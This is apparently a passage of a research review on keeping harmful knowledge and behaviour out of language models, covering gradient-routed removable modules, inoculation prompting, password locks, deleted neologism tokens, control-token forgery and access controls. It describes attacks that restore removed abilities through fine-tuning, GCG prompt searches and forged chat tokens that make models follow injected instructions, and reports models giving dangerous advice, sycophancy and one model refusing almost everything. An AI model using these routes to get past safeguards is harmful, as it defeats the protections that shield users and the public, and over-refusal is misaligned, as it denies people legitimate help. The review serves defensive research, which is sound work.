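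For toxicity, therefore, a developer who chooses labels over filtering gives up little tamper resistance, because a user with the weights could easily make either model abusive. The mixture formula gives the same ranking of risks for a different reason, since a label can add more for rare material than for common abuse.

### Gradient routing and removable modules

Filtering also keeps hazardous knowledge from people with a legitimate use for it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model for them and another for everyone else, but each extra combination of subjects would require another full training run. Gradient routing is meant to achieve the same result in a single run.

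In ordinary training, every example produces a gradient, a set of small corrections to all of the model's weights. Gradient routing uses a label on the example to choose which weights those corrections change. Knowledge from the labelled text then collects in a chosen part of the network, which the developer can delete. Like conditional training, gradient routing depends on labelled data, but the label selects weights instead of appearing in the text.

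Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their version GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has a large core block and one small module for each sensitive subject. If *h* is the layer's input, its output is

core(h) + Σ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(h)

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. In their experiments with real dual-use text, training and use worked as follows:

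1. On general text, the core weights always learned. In about a fifth of batches, one random module was also on and learned too, so that general performance would not depend on which modules were present.
2. On text about a sensitive subject, the core and that subject's module worked together to predict the next token. The module always learned, but the core weights learned from only about half of these batches.
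3. After training, the operator could switch each module on or off, or delete it.

Letting the core weights learn from some of the sensitive text is a compromise between clean separation and general performance. In tests on children's stories, never updating the core weights on sensitive text gave the cleanest separation but made the model worse at everything else. Always updating them gave the best general performance, but fine-tuning then restored almost all of the removed ability.

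The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code. The model has four modules that can each be on or off, giving 16 configurations. The researchers mainly tested the five configurations with at most one module on, and also tested the model with all four on.

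#### How well removal holds

Roland and colleagues compare models using a compute ratio. They find how far into its training an ordinary model predicted a given type of text as well as the tested model does, and divide that amount of training by the length of the whole run. A ratio of 1 means the tested model matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 means it is only as good as the ordinary model was halfway through. If a subject has been removed from a model, the ratio for text on that subject should be low, and should stay low after an attacker fine-tunes the model.

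The smallest experiment used a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with four story topics in place of dangerous subjects. The attack trained the model for 75 steps on 128 text sequences from each removed topic. MaxEnt, the unlearning method in the comparison, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the text it should forget.

| Method | General text | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
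|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

All three methods became less effective under attack. The attack closed 38% of the gap between the original ratio and the ordinary model's ratio for GRAM, 41% for filtering, and 89% for MaxEnt. Even the filtered models had a ratio of 0.78 before the attack, because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens also applies to other stories.

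The results were similar on the real dual-use text. GRAM did about as well as filtering at removing subjects and resisting their recovery, with a fifth as much training for five configurations. Fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's unlearning, and Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* concludes that the unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues saw an advantage in unlearning over refusal training. That advantage may hold against an attacker who can only type prompts, but for a method like MaxEnt it largely disappears once the attacker can train the model.

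But these attacks were small. The attack on the 800-million-parameter model used about half a million tokens per subject, though it could repeat them up to 200 times. O'Brien and colleagues used almost 600 times as much text in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect that more data or computing power would allow partial recovery, even from filtered models.

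Roland and colleagues also repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Relative to ordinary models of the same size, larger models were worse at the removed subjects and recovered less after fine-tuning. Some of this extra resistance comes from the test design, because the attack used the same amount of text at every size while the ordinary model's training data grew with model size. They caution that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A large model without its virology module may know more virology than a small one that has it. The two largest sizes had only one training run each, and the retained virology result at 5 billion parameters was unexpectedly high.

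#### Missing labels and a simpler alternative

Filtering works only if the developer can identify the dangerous text. To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed half of them at random and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and the other methods had to treat the unlabelled text as general text. GRAM kept every module on for such text, so the relevant module could still learn from it. After module removal, GRAM's average compute ratio for the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Once a module had specialised in a subject, it apparently absorbed much of what the model learned from unlabelled text on that subject. In practice, labels may not be missing at random, because a classifier is more likely to overlook unusual or disguised material. The experiment did not test that case.

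A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when every label was present. The researchers trained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained a small add-on for each sensitive subject. A developer could publish the frozen model and keep the add-ons private. But turning on all the add-ons together lowered performance on every type of text, whereas GRAM's virology performance held steady with all four modules on.

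#### Use in open releases

Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights. This would avoid the main weakness of a control token, which is that the harmful mode it gives access to remains in the weights. Modules that are turned off but still published offer no protection. The researchers could restore a subject to the ordinary model's level by gradually raising the strength of its module from 0 to 1, and anyone with the full weights could do the same.

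GRAM is far from ready for this use. Anthropic has not applied it to any production model and does not know whether it ever will. The experiments measured only how well models predict text, so they don't show whether someone misusing a model could get a usable answer. Nobody knows how instruction tuning or refusal training would affect the separation between modules. Some knowledge may also be impossible to separate. Defending a computer network requires many of the same facts as attacking one, so deleting one ability would damage the other. Toxicity and compliance seem to need little specialised knowledge, so a module for them might be easy to delete but also easy for an attacker to replace.

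### Observations of released models

Tests of models that people already use can show how often harmful output occurs outside laboratory experiments. For *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that opposes antisemitism, gave ten prompts to 17 open models and ran each prompt ten times per model, for 1,700 replies. A request about untraceable guns and silencers produced harmful content 68% of the time, and one for Holocaust denial material did so 14% of the time. A request for the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops produced harmful replies 44% of the time, although the details were often wrong.

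The researchers combined rates of refusal, evasion and harmful content into a score out of 100. Among the open models in the main results, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, at 84, and Google's Gemma-3 lowest, at 57. The researchers left gpt-oss-20b out of most results because it refused almost everything, which gave it a score of 99. Of the two closed OpenAI models used for comparison, GPT-4o scored 94 and the newer GPT-5 scored 75.

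These numbers are hard to interpret because the ADL researchers scored replies by searching for words such as "weapon" and "racist", which also appear in replies that explain why a request is dangerous or a stereotype is false. GPT-5's low score may partly reflect this, since OpenAI designed it to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o would have refused. The researchers reviewed some replies themselves but accept that they may have misclassified others. They did not report the system prompts or sampling settings, and describe the study as exploratory.

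They sent ordinary prompts to unmodified models, so their results describe what a person gets by typing a request. Dombrowski and colleagues' measurements suggest that refusal rates like these are weak evidence of what the same models would do after someone removed their safeguards.

The ADL's results can't show whether conditional training contributed to the harmful replies. The models differ in developer, size, training text and refusal training. A harmful reply might result from weak refusals, a general tendency to follow instructions, or labels in the training data, and published documentation often lacks the detail to rule any of these out. Casper and colleagues note that it often omits even how much text the developer filtered. To attribute a reply to labels, researchers would need to know that the developer used them and compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without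 them.

#### What is public

A few conditionally trained models are available for a more careful test, including NVIDIA's SteerLM model, which has an adjustable toxicity setting, and Maini and colleagues' SafeLM. The SafeLM paper discloses the model's harmfulness tag. Maini and colleagues also published the refusal dialogues, about 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text, and a classifier that scores how unsafe a text is. The datasets consist of safe versions of harmful material, but someone could use the classifier to collect harmful text as easily as to remove it.

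Other researchers have been more selective about what they release. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models but withheld the documents that the filter removed. Roland and colleagues published the code for GRAM. Si and colleagues' public variant lacks the unfiltered mode, so researchers can't use it to measure how much work that mode would have saved.

SafeLM may be the easiest way to start the missing comparison. Researchers could fine-tune it and Maini and colleagues' ordinary web-text model on the same harmful examples, and count how many examples each model needs to reach a given rate of compliance. They could then add the harmfulness tag to SafeLM's prompts and see whether it needs fewer examples. Any difference between the two models might come from the rewritten text and refusals in SafeLM's pretraining. The tag's effect would be easier to interpret, because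 SafeLM's weights would be the same with and without it.

### Testing before release

Developers of open models have mostly published safety results for models with their safeguards intact. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the public documents in 2025 and found no reports from Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek of tests for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed. In a 2026 review, Casper and colleagues sort 16 open technical problems into five categories, including tests under tampering, the choice of training data, training methods that resist tampering, and ways of tracing modified models after release. They describe the field as young, with little research on safety tools made specifically for open models.

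They also discuss staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access and publishes the weights only after watching how people use the model. This would be especially useful for a conditionally trained model, because during the limited stage the developer could look for phrases that unexpectedly set off the harmful mode, and could still correct the model or keep its weights private. Before publishing the weights, the developer would also need to test the model with the harmful label in place and again after further training, since people who download the model can add the label or train it further themselves.

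## Tests of safeguards on the conditioning interface

Any user can type a label made of ordinary words. Kwon and colleagues, among others, found that differently worded prompts can have the same effect, so blocking the label's exact wording would help little. A developer can instead change how the model learns the label, or choose a label that nobody can type. The provider can also put checks around the model.

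### Adding clean examples

Inoculation normally puts the same prompt before every training example, so the model is never trained to behave well without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) propose stratified inoculation to fix this. The method needs a small set of clean examples, which show the useful trait without the harmful one. The clean examples get varied prompts that do not ask for the harmful trait, including some that forbid it, while every other example gets the inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the researchers repeated these until they made up 25% of the training run.

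Tests of this method covered six pairs of traits on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Leakage was lower than with ordinary inoculation for all six pairs, and on average the models kept more of the useful trait. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the varied prompts matter as well as the extra clean data.

The method depends on sorting the examples correctly. When 5% of the supposedly clean examples also showed the harmful trait, the average leakage score rose from 22.4 to 29.7 out of 100. When half did, the score reached 58.9. The opposite mistake, putting the inoculation prompt before clean examples, had little effect on leakage. A developer should therefore treat an example as clean only when confident that it is.

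Someone who types the inoculation prompt still gets the harmful behaviour. Dymkiewicz and colleagues put clean answers after some of the inoculation prompts, which weakened the behaviour roughly in proportion to the share of answers they replaced. Much of it remained even when they replaced half.

### Locking the label with a password

A password lock adds a clause to the inoculation prompt, stating that the prompt applies only when a certain rare word is present. In training, the harmful examples include the correct word, and the clean ones include a wrong word or none. The provider can then delete the correct word from users' requests, so typing the rest of the prompt should have little effect.

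Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the password safeguard on models that had learned to give dangerous advice. They compared each model with one trained on the same examples without the password clauses. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to 48 open-ended questions.

| Model and prompt | Financial advice | Extreme-sports advice | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock, inoculation prompt | 66.6% | 25.9% | 58.6% |
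| Lock, inoculation prompt with the correct password | 76.8% | 49.6% | 71.0% |
| Lock, most effective prompt with a missing, wrong or altered password | 16.4% | 3.6% | 14.6% |
| Lock, ordinary assistant prompt | 11.0% | 2.7% | 12.2% |

The lock removed at least three quarters of the misalignment that a user could get by typing the label. But a user who knew the password could get 10 to 24 percentage points more misalignment than the unlocked model produced. The lock moved control to whoever holds the label, as the mixture argument implies for labels in general.

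A later test, in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), had less favourable results. It used password-locked versions of three newer models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and OLMo 3.1 32B, and a judging model rated how dangerous their advice was on a scale from 0 to 1. With a wrong password or a slightly altered version of the correct one, the rating was 0.14 to 0.55 higher than the original model's. Even when all standard spellings of the password were filtered out, near-spellings still triggered dangerous advice from Qwen, almost any variant did so with Gemma, and OLMo responded to the clause with no password in it.

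A reserved token should be harder to imitate than a word. In a pilot, Dymkiewicz and colleagues used a reserved token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary as the password for a harmless trait, writing poetically. They trained only one model. Its average score for poetic style was 74.4 out of 100 with the inoculation prompt and the token, and at most 17.3 with the same prompt and no token. With the token and an ordinary assistant prompt, it averaged 20.0. The separation is promising, but it protects a service only if users cannot put the real token into their text, and many tokenizers allow this.

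### Replacing the prompt with removable weights

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, dispense with the prompt altogether. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model or detach from it. Their method has three steps:

1. They train one adapter on examples that show only the harmful trait.
2. They attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data.
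3. They discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

Training with an adapter, like training with an inoculation prompt, should leave the model little to learn about the harmful trait. Unlike a prompt, an adapter can also supply behaviour that the starting model cannot or will not produce. In one experiment, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that the model did not know. Models trained with an adapter learned French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas inoculation prompting did not prevent models from learning the cipher. A control adapter with random weights gave no protection.

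They then looked for accidental triggers in three settings where inoculation prompting had left some. They found none after training with the basic adapter. Two more elaborate versions, which learn when to apply the adapter and how strongly, kept more of the useful trait but left some triggers, though weaker ones than inoculation prompting did.

Riché and colleagues also ran an automated audit, in case their own list of prompts had missed something. An auditing program held 20 ten-turn conversations with each model, and they kept the 50 user prompts that had brought out the most harm. They then tried the pooled prompts on every model. The prompts did not make the basic adapter's models significantly more misaligned than the untouched ones. The researchers call this weak evidence that the triggers are gone or much rarer.

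The basic adapter also suppresses useful traits. In Africa and Holmes's test on dangerous sports advice, the models were also meant to learn to include historical background, but after training with an adapter they did so in at most 6% of answers. Gemma gave misaligned answers 44.3% of the time when a prompt openly asked for dangerous advice. The discarded adapter is a further risk, because anyone who obtained it could probably reattach it to the model and restore the harmful behavior.

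### Learning a new word, then deleting it

Africa and Holmes combine the clean examples of stratified inoculation with a label that no user can type. A neologism is a new word, and here it is a new token that has a meaning for the model but is missing from the version that the public uses. The method works as follows:

1. They collect about 1,000 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but only one shows the harmful trait.
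2. They add a token to the vocabulary. It has an input row, the numbers that the model reads when the token appears, and an output row, which the model uses to predict it. Both start as copies of the rows for an unrelated common word.
3. They freeze the rest of the model and train only these two rows. The model has to name the trait in an answer, say whether an answer shows it, and choose which of two answers shows more of it, among other exercises.
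4. They freeze the rows and fine-tune the model on 5,000 examples. The harmful answers have the new token as their whole system prompt. The clean answers make up half of the examples and have varied prompts without the token.
5. They delete the two rows before deployment.

If *e* is the input row and *u* the output row, step 3 minimises

loss(e, u) = −average log p(a | q) + 0.1 × Σ max(0, ‖v‖ − m)²

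Here *q* is an exercise, *a* is its correct answer, and *m* is the median length of the input rows in the vocabulary. The sum covers the two rows, each written *v*, and penalises a row that grows longer than *m*. Once the rows are removed, the tokenizer turns whatever a user types into ordinary tokens, and the user can reach the harmful trait only through some other prompt with a similar effect.

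#### Typed requests for dangerous advice

The next table compares the methods on extreme-sports advice, with results averaged over three training runs. Misalignment is the share of bad answers to the eight standard open-ended questions when a user types the English inoculation prompt or a close variant. The useful trait is historical background. With GRAFT, the developer applies gradient routing during fine-tuning and then deletes the weights that learned from the harmful examples.

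| Method | Misaligned: Qwen | Misaligned: Gemma | Misaligned: OLMo | Useful trait: Qwen | Useful trait: Gemma | Useful trait: OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 54.2% | 38.7% | 1.7% | 89.7% | 94.5% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary inoculation | 43.9% | 28.7% | 13.9% | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| Stratified inoculation | 32.1% | 19.5% | 12.2% | 96.2% | 77.0% | 48.5% |
| Password lock | 4.0% | 4.6% | 2.8% | 97.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% |
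| Inoculation adapter | 8.4% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Neologism | 0.1% | 5.6% | 1.0% | 98.5% | 89.2% | 48.8% |
| GRAFT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.2% | 12.7% | 75.7% |

An English label made misuse easier on OLMo and harder on Qwen and Gemma. Without inoculation, OLMo hardly responded to the typed prompt, so training with that prompt created a trigger. Qwen and Gemma already responded strongly to the prompt, and inoculation reduced its effect.

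The neologism method did well on all three. Africa and Holmes ran the same comparison for financial and medical advice and for unpopular tastes in art. They excluded cases where the untouched model already followed the label or no model showed the trait. In the remaining cases, typed labels produced misalignment in 12% to 32% of answers after stratified inoculation and in at most 8% after the neologism method. Leakage was about the same for both methods. The main drawback of the neologism method was that OLMo lost much of the useful trait on some tasks. On medical advice, OLMo included historical background in only 14.8% of answers after the neologism method, compared with 54.7% after stratified inoculation.

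The researchers also tried 21 other prompts, including translations of the label, malicious characters and imitations of the token's spelling. For sports and finance, none raised the danger rating more than 0.02 above the untouched model's under the same prompt. For medical advice, one prompt raised Gemma's rating by 0.27. After seeing other results, the researchers designed a stricter measure that counted only dangerous advice a novice might believe. One prompt with a reckless character raised the share of such answers in Gemma's sports advice by 37 percentage points. The protection is therefore strongest on Qwen and has gaps on Gemma.

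#### Why the token needs training

Adding a new token does not by itself protect a model. Africa and Holmes repeated the procedure without step 3, leaving the token as a copy of the common word. On Qwen and Gemma, typing that word then brought back almost as much dangerous advice as using the token. When they instead set the token to random numbers, typing a single letter brought back part of the behaviour on Qwen. The models had apparently learned to respond to any one-token system prompt.

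To see how far the trained token was from anything a user could type, the researchers recorded the model's internal state under about 1,040 typed prompts and under the token. They then calculated

isolation = distance from the token's state to the nearest typed state / typical distance between neighbouring typed states

On sports advice, isolation was 7.9 for Qwen, 2.7 for Gemma and 22.4 for OLMo. When typed prompts replaced the token, 95% of them scored 2.1 or less. But isolation did not guarantee protection in later tests, because a harmful trait can also leak without any label.

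The method does not remove the harmful trait from the model. When the researchers put the deleted rows back, the dangerous advice returned. Africa and Holmes see this as an advantage for a developer who wants to keep a dual-use ability for trusted users.

#### Sycophancy and harassment

The method failed on two other kinds of training data. One taught Qwen and OLMo to agree with a user's arithmetic answers. After neologism training, Qwen agreed with wrong answers 27.4% of the time without being asked to, compared with 29.8% after training without inoculation and 17.7% after stratified inoculation. The token was well isolated but had absorbed very little of the trait.

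The other dataset contained the hostile Reddit replies that Wichers and colleagues had used. Its results include the untouched models, which most inoculation studies leave out. The table gives harassment scores out of 100.

| Model | Asked to be mean: Qwen | Asked: Gemma | Asked: OLMo | Not asked: Qwen | Not asked: Gemma | Not asked: OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 59 | 13 | 65 | – | – | – |
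| Fine-tuned without inoculation | 60 | 59 | 82 | 25 | 23 | 9 |
| Stratified inoculation | 25 | 25 | 26 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Neologism | 50 | 54 | 41 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The original Qwen and OLMo models were already abusive on request, so inoculation gave a misuser nothing new, and stratified inoculation made them much milder. The original Gemma stayed mild when asked to be mean, but every kind of fine-tuning made it more abusive. Stratified inoculation left Gemma less abusive than ordinary fine-tuning did but more abusive than the original model, so whether it looks protective or harmful depends on the baseline.

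As in Wichers and colleagues' experiment, the English label probably did well because the model had practised answering it with only moderately abusive replies, whereas a model trained under the new token has had no such practice. The scores are rough because all of the fine-tuned models often wrote incoherent replies. OLMo was also more abusive without being asked after either kind of inoculation than after ordinary fine-tuning.

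#### Hiding a trait or deleting it

GRAFT suppressed harassment far better than the neologism method, with scores below 5 on Qwen and OLMo whether or not the prompt asked for abuse. On the four main tasks, it leaked less in 11 of 12 combinations of task and model. But the harmful examples also taught the useful trait, so deleting what the model had learned from them removed some of the useful trait along with some of the harmful one, most severely on Gemma. GRAFT failed altogether in three of the 11 further combinations, and in one of these Gemma wrote nonsense once the harmful weights were gone. Africa and Holmes marked every harmful example, so they did not test GRAFT's intended advantage, which is coping with harmful examples that the developer has missed.

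Deletion has a clearer advantage against someone who has the weights. Africa and Holmes used GCG, the automated search that Li and colleagues also used, to look for system prompts that would bring back dangerous advice. The table shows the highest share of answers that were both dangerous and believable, with sports first and finance second.

| Model | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 15%, 4% | 5%, 11% | 16%, 8% |
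| Stratified inoculation with extra clean examples | 22%, 69% | 78%, 61% | 75%, 50% |
| Neologism | 4%, 6% | 71%, 53% | 42%, 25% |

The search recovered much of the behaviour on Gemma. On OLMo, it recovered about half as much as it did under stratified inoculation, and on Qwen it recovered nothing beyond the untouched model's level. With GRAFT, no prompt from these searches, or from a search aimed at GRAFT itself, produced such advice in more than 2.5% of answers.

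Prompts found on the stratified version of Gemma also worked on the neologism version, in 44% of sports answers and 41% of finance answers. A user without the weights could copy a prompt that someone else had found on a similar model. All of the prompts contained open requests for bad advice among strings of gibberish, so a filter on user input might catch them.

Africa and Holmes tested only attacks that work through prompts. They expect that someone with the weights could undo the protection by altering the model directly, and that someone who also had the token's rows could simply reinsert them.

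### Labels that only the server can write

A provider that wants to switch the harmful mode on can't use token deletion as a safeguard. Token Inoculation needs its token at run time, and the switchable model of Si and colleagues needs its secret strings. The provider must therefore control who can enter the token or strings. *SudoLM* (2024) describes a model that gives restricted knowledge only when a secret key appears in the user's input, but anyone who learns the key can use it.

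Having the server write the label after checking the user's account is safer. In *StruQ* (2024), the serving software similarly marks the boundaries between instructions and data with reserved tokens, and repeatedly removes the tokens' names from users' text to stop users from forging those boundaries.

Standard tokenizers do not enforce the separation between control tokens and user text. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited the control tokens that mark turns, roles and tool results in 256 widely downloaded chat models. In every model, an attacker could produce at least one real control token by typing its name. The usual remedy is a setting that treats these names as ordinary text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers still allowed this with the setting on, because it covers only tokens that the developer has declared special. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) reports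 the same gap in a census of 400 models. A developer who adds a token for a harmful mode and forgets to declare it special may let any user produce that token by typing its name.

Yang and colleagues give control tokens no name that user text can match. Ordinary tokenizers look up the names of control tokens before splitting the rest of the text. The new scheme processes users' text with a copy of the tokenizer that lacks this lookup table, while the server's template inserts the control tokens directly by number. Yang and colleagues tested 16,415 altered versions of control-token names. With no defence, 27.3% put a control token into the input. With the usual setting, 5.1% did, and with the new scheme none could. Filters that delete the names also blocked all of them, but they damage legitimate text, such as a programmer's question about a chat template.

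Blocking the real token may not be enough, because a model can also respond to text that looks like it. In tests on five models, a forged user turn made the model follow an injected instruction 99.9% of the time with ordinary tokenization and 92.8% with the new tokenization scheme. The new scheme helped much more when the system prompt told the model to treat the user's text as data, reducing the rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 98.3% to 50.0%. These tokens mark turns in a conversation, so the rates do not carry over to a harmful label. Lee and colleagues' simple typed-token attack failed against Token Inoculation, but a provider would still need to search for effective look-alikes. The scheme also gives no protection if a service lets customers send token numbers instead of text.

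### Filters, logs and verified users

Classifiers that check requests and replies can block a harmful reply even when an unexpected phrase triggers the harmful mode. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers follow a written list of what content to allow, and focus on a few severe harms, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This narrow focus keeps mistaken refusals down, but leaves most insults or bad financial advice to other safeguards. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for people who could defeat an updated version of the classifiers with a universal jailbreak.

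A classifier cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes basing access on who is asking. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories, and the provider would set a check for each one. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. If a reply falls into a category the user has not unlocked, the system could refuse or, in doubtful cases, answer and keep a more detailed log.

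The verification scheme would also hinder attackers who break a dangerous request into innocent-looking questions, since the system would refuse the sensitive ones by default. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. But these are estimates, and Wybitul has not tested the proposal. Linking people's identities to their questions creates a risk of surveillance, and the scheme could exclude researchers in countries that do not issue the required certificates.

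AI companies now run similar schemes for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes three levels of access for approved security professionals, who face fewer blocking classifiers. Members must normally let the company retain their data so that it can look for misuse, with some exemptions. In OpenAI's Daybreak programme, an approved user can switch on reduced refusals for a single request. Stolen accounts are an obvious weakness. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI checks a government identity document and, since September 2026, has required individual members of its trusted-access programme to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey.

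A provider could use the same kind of account check to decide when its server adds a harmful label. The label would then not need to be secret, because knowing it would not be enough to use it.

The table compares the safeguards across the three levels of access. The entries for people who can only type prompts are based mostly on experiments. The other entries, except for the GCG searches, are based on how each safeguard works.

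| Safeguard | Can only type prompts | Controls the serving software | Holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified inoculation | Less leakage, but the typed label still works | No barrier | No barrier |
| Password lock | Weakens the typed label, but altered passwords can reopen the lock | Can insert the password if they know it | The same, and can search for substitutes |
| Inoculation adapter | Few accidental triggers, but an open request worked on one of three models | Needs the discarded adapter | Can attach the adapter if they have it, or train the trait back in |
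| Neologism with deleted rows | Typed labels mostly fail for dangerous advice, but not for harassment | Needs the deleted rows | GCG worked on two of three models |
| GRAFT | Typed prompts failed, at some cost to useful traits | Needs the deleted weights | GCG failed, but further training could restore the trait |
| Labels only the server can write | Cannot insert the token, but look-alikes may work | Can insert the token | Can insert the token |
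| Classifiers and logs | Can catch harmful requests whatever the trigger | Can switch them off | Not present unless the person adds them |
| Access for verified users | Needs an approved or stolen account | Can bypass the check | No barrier |
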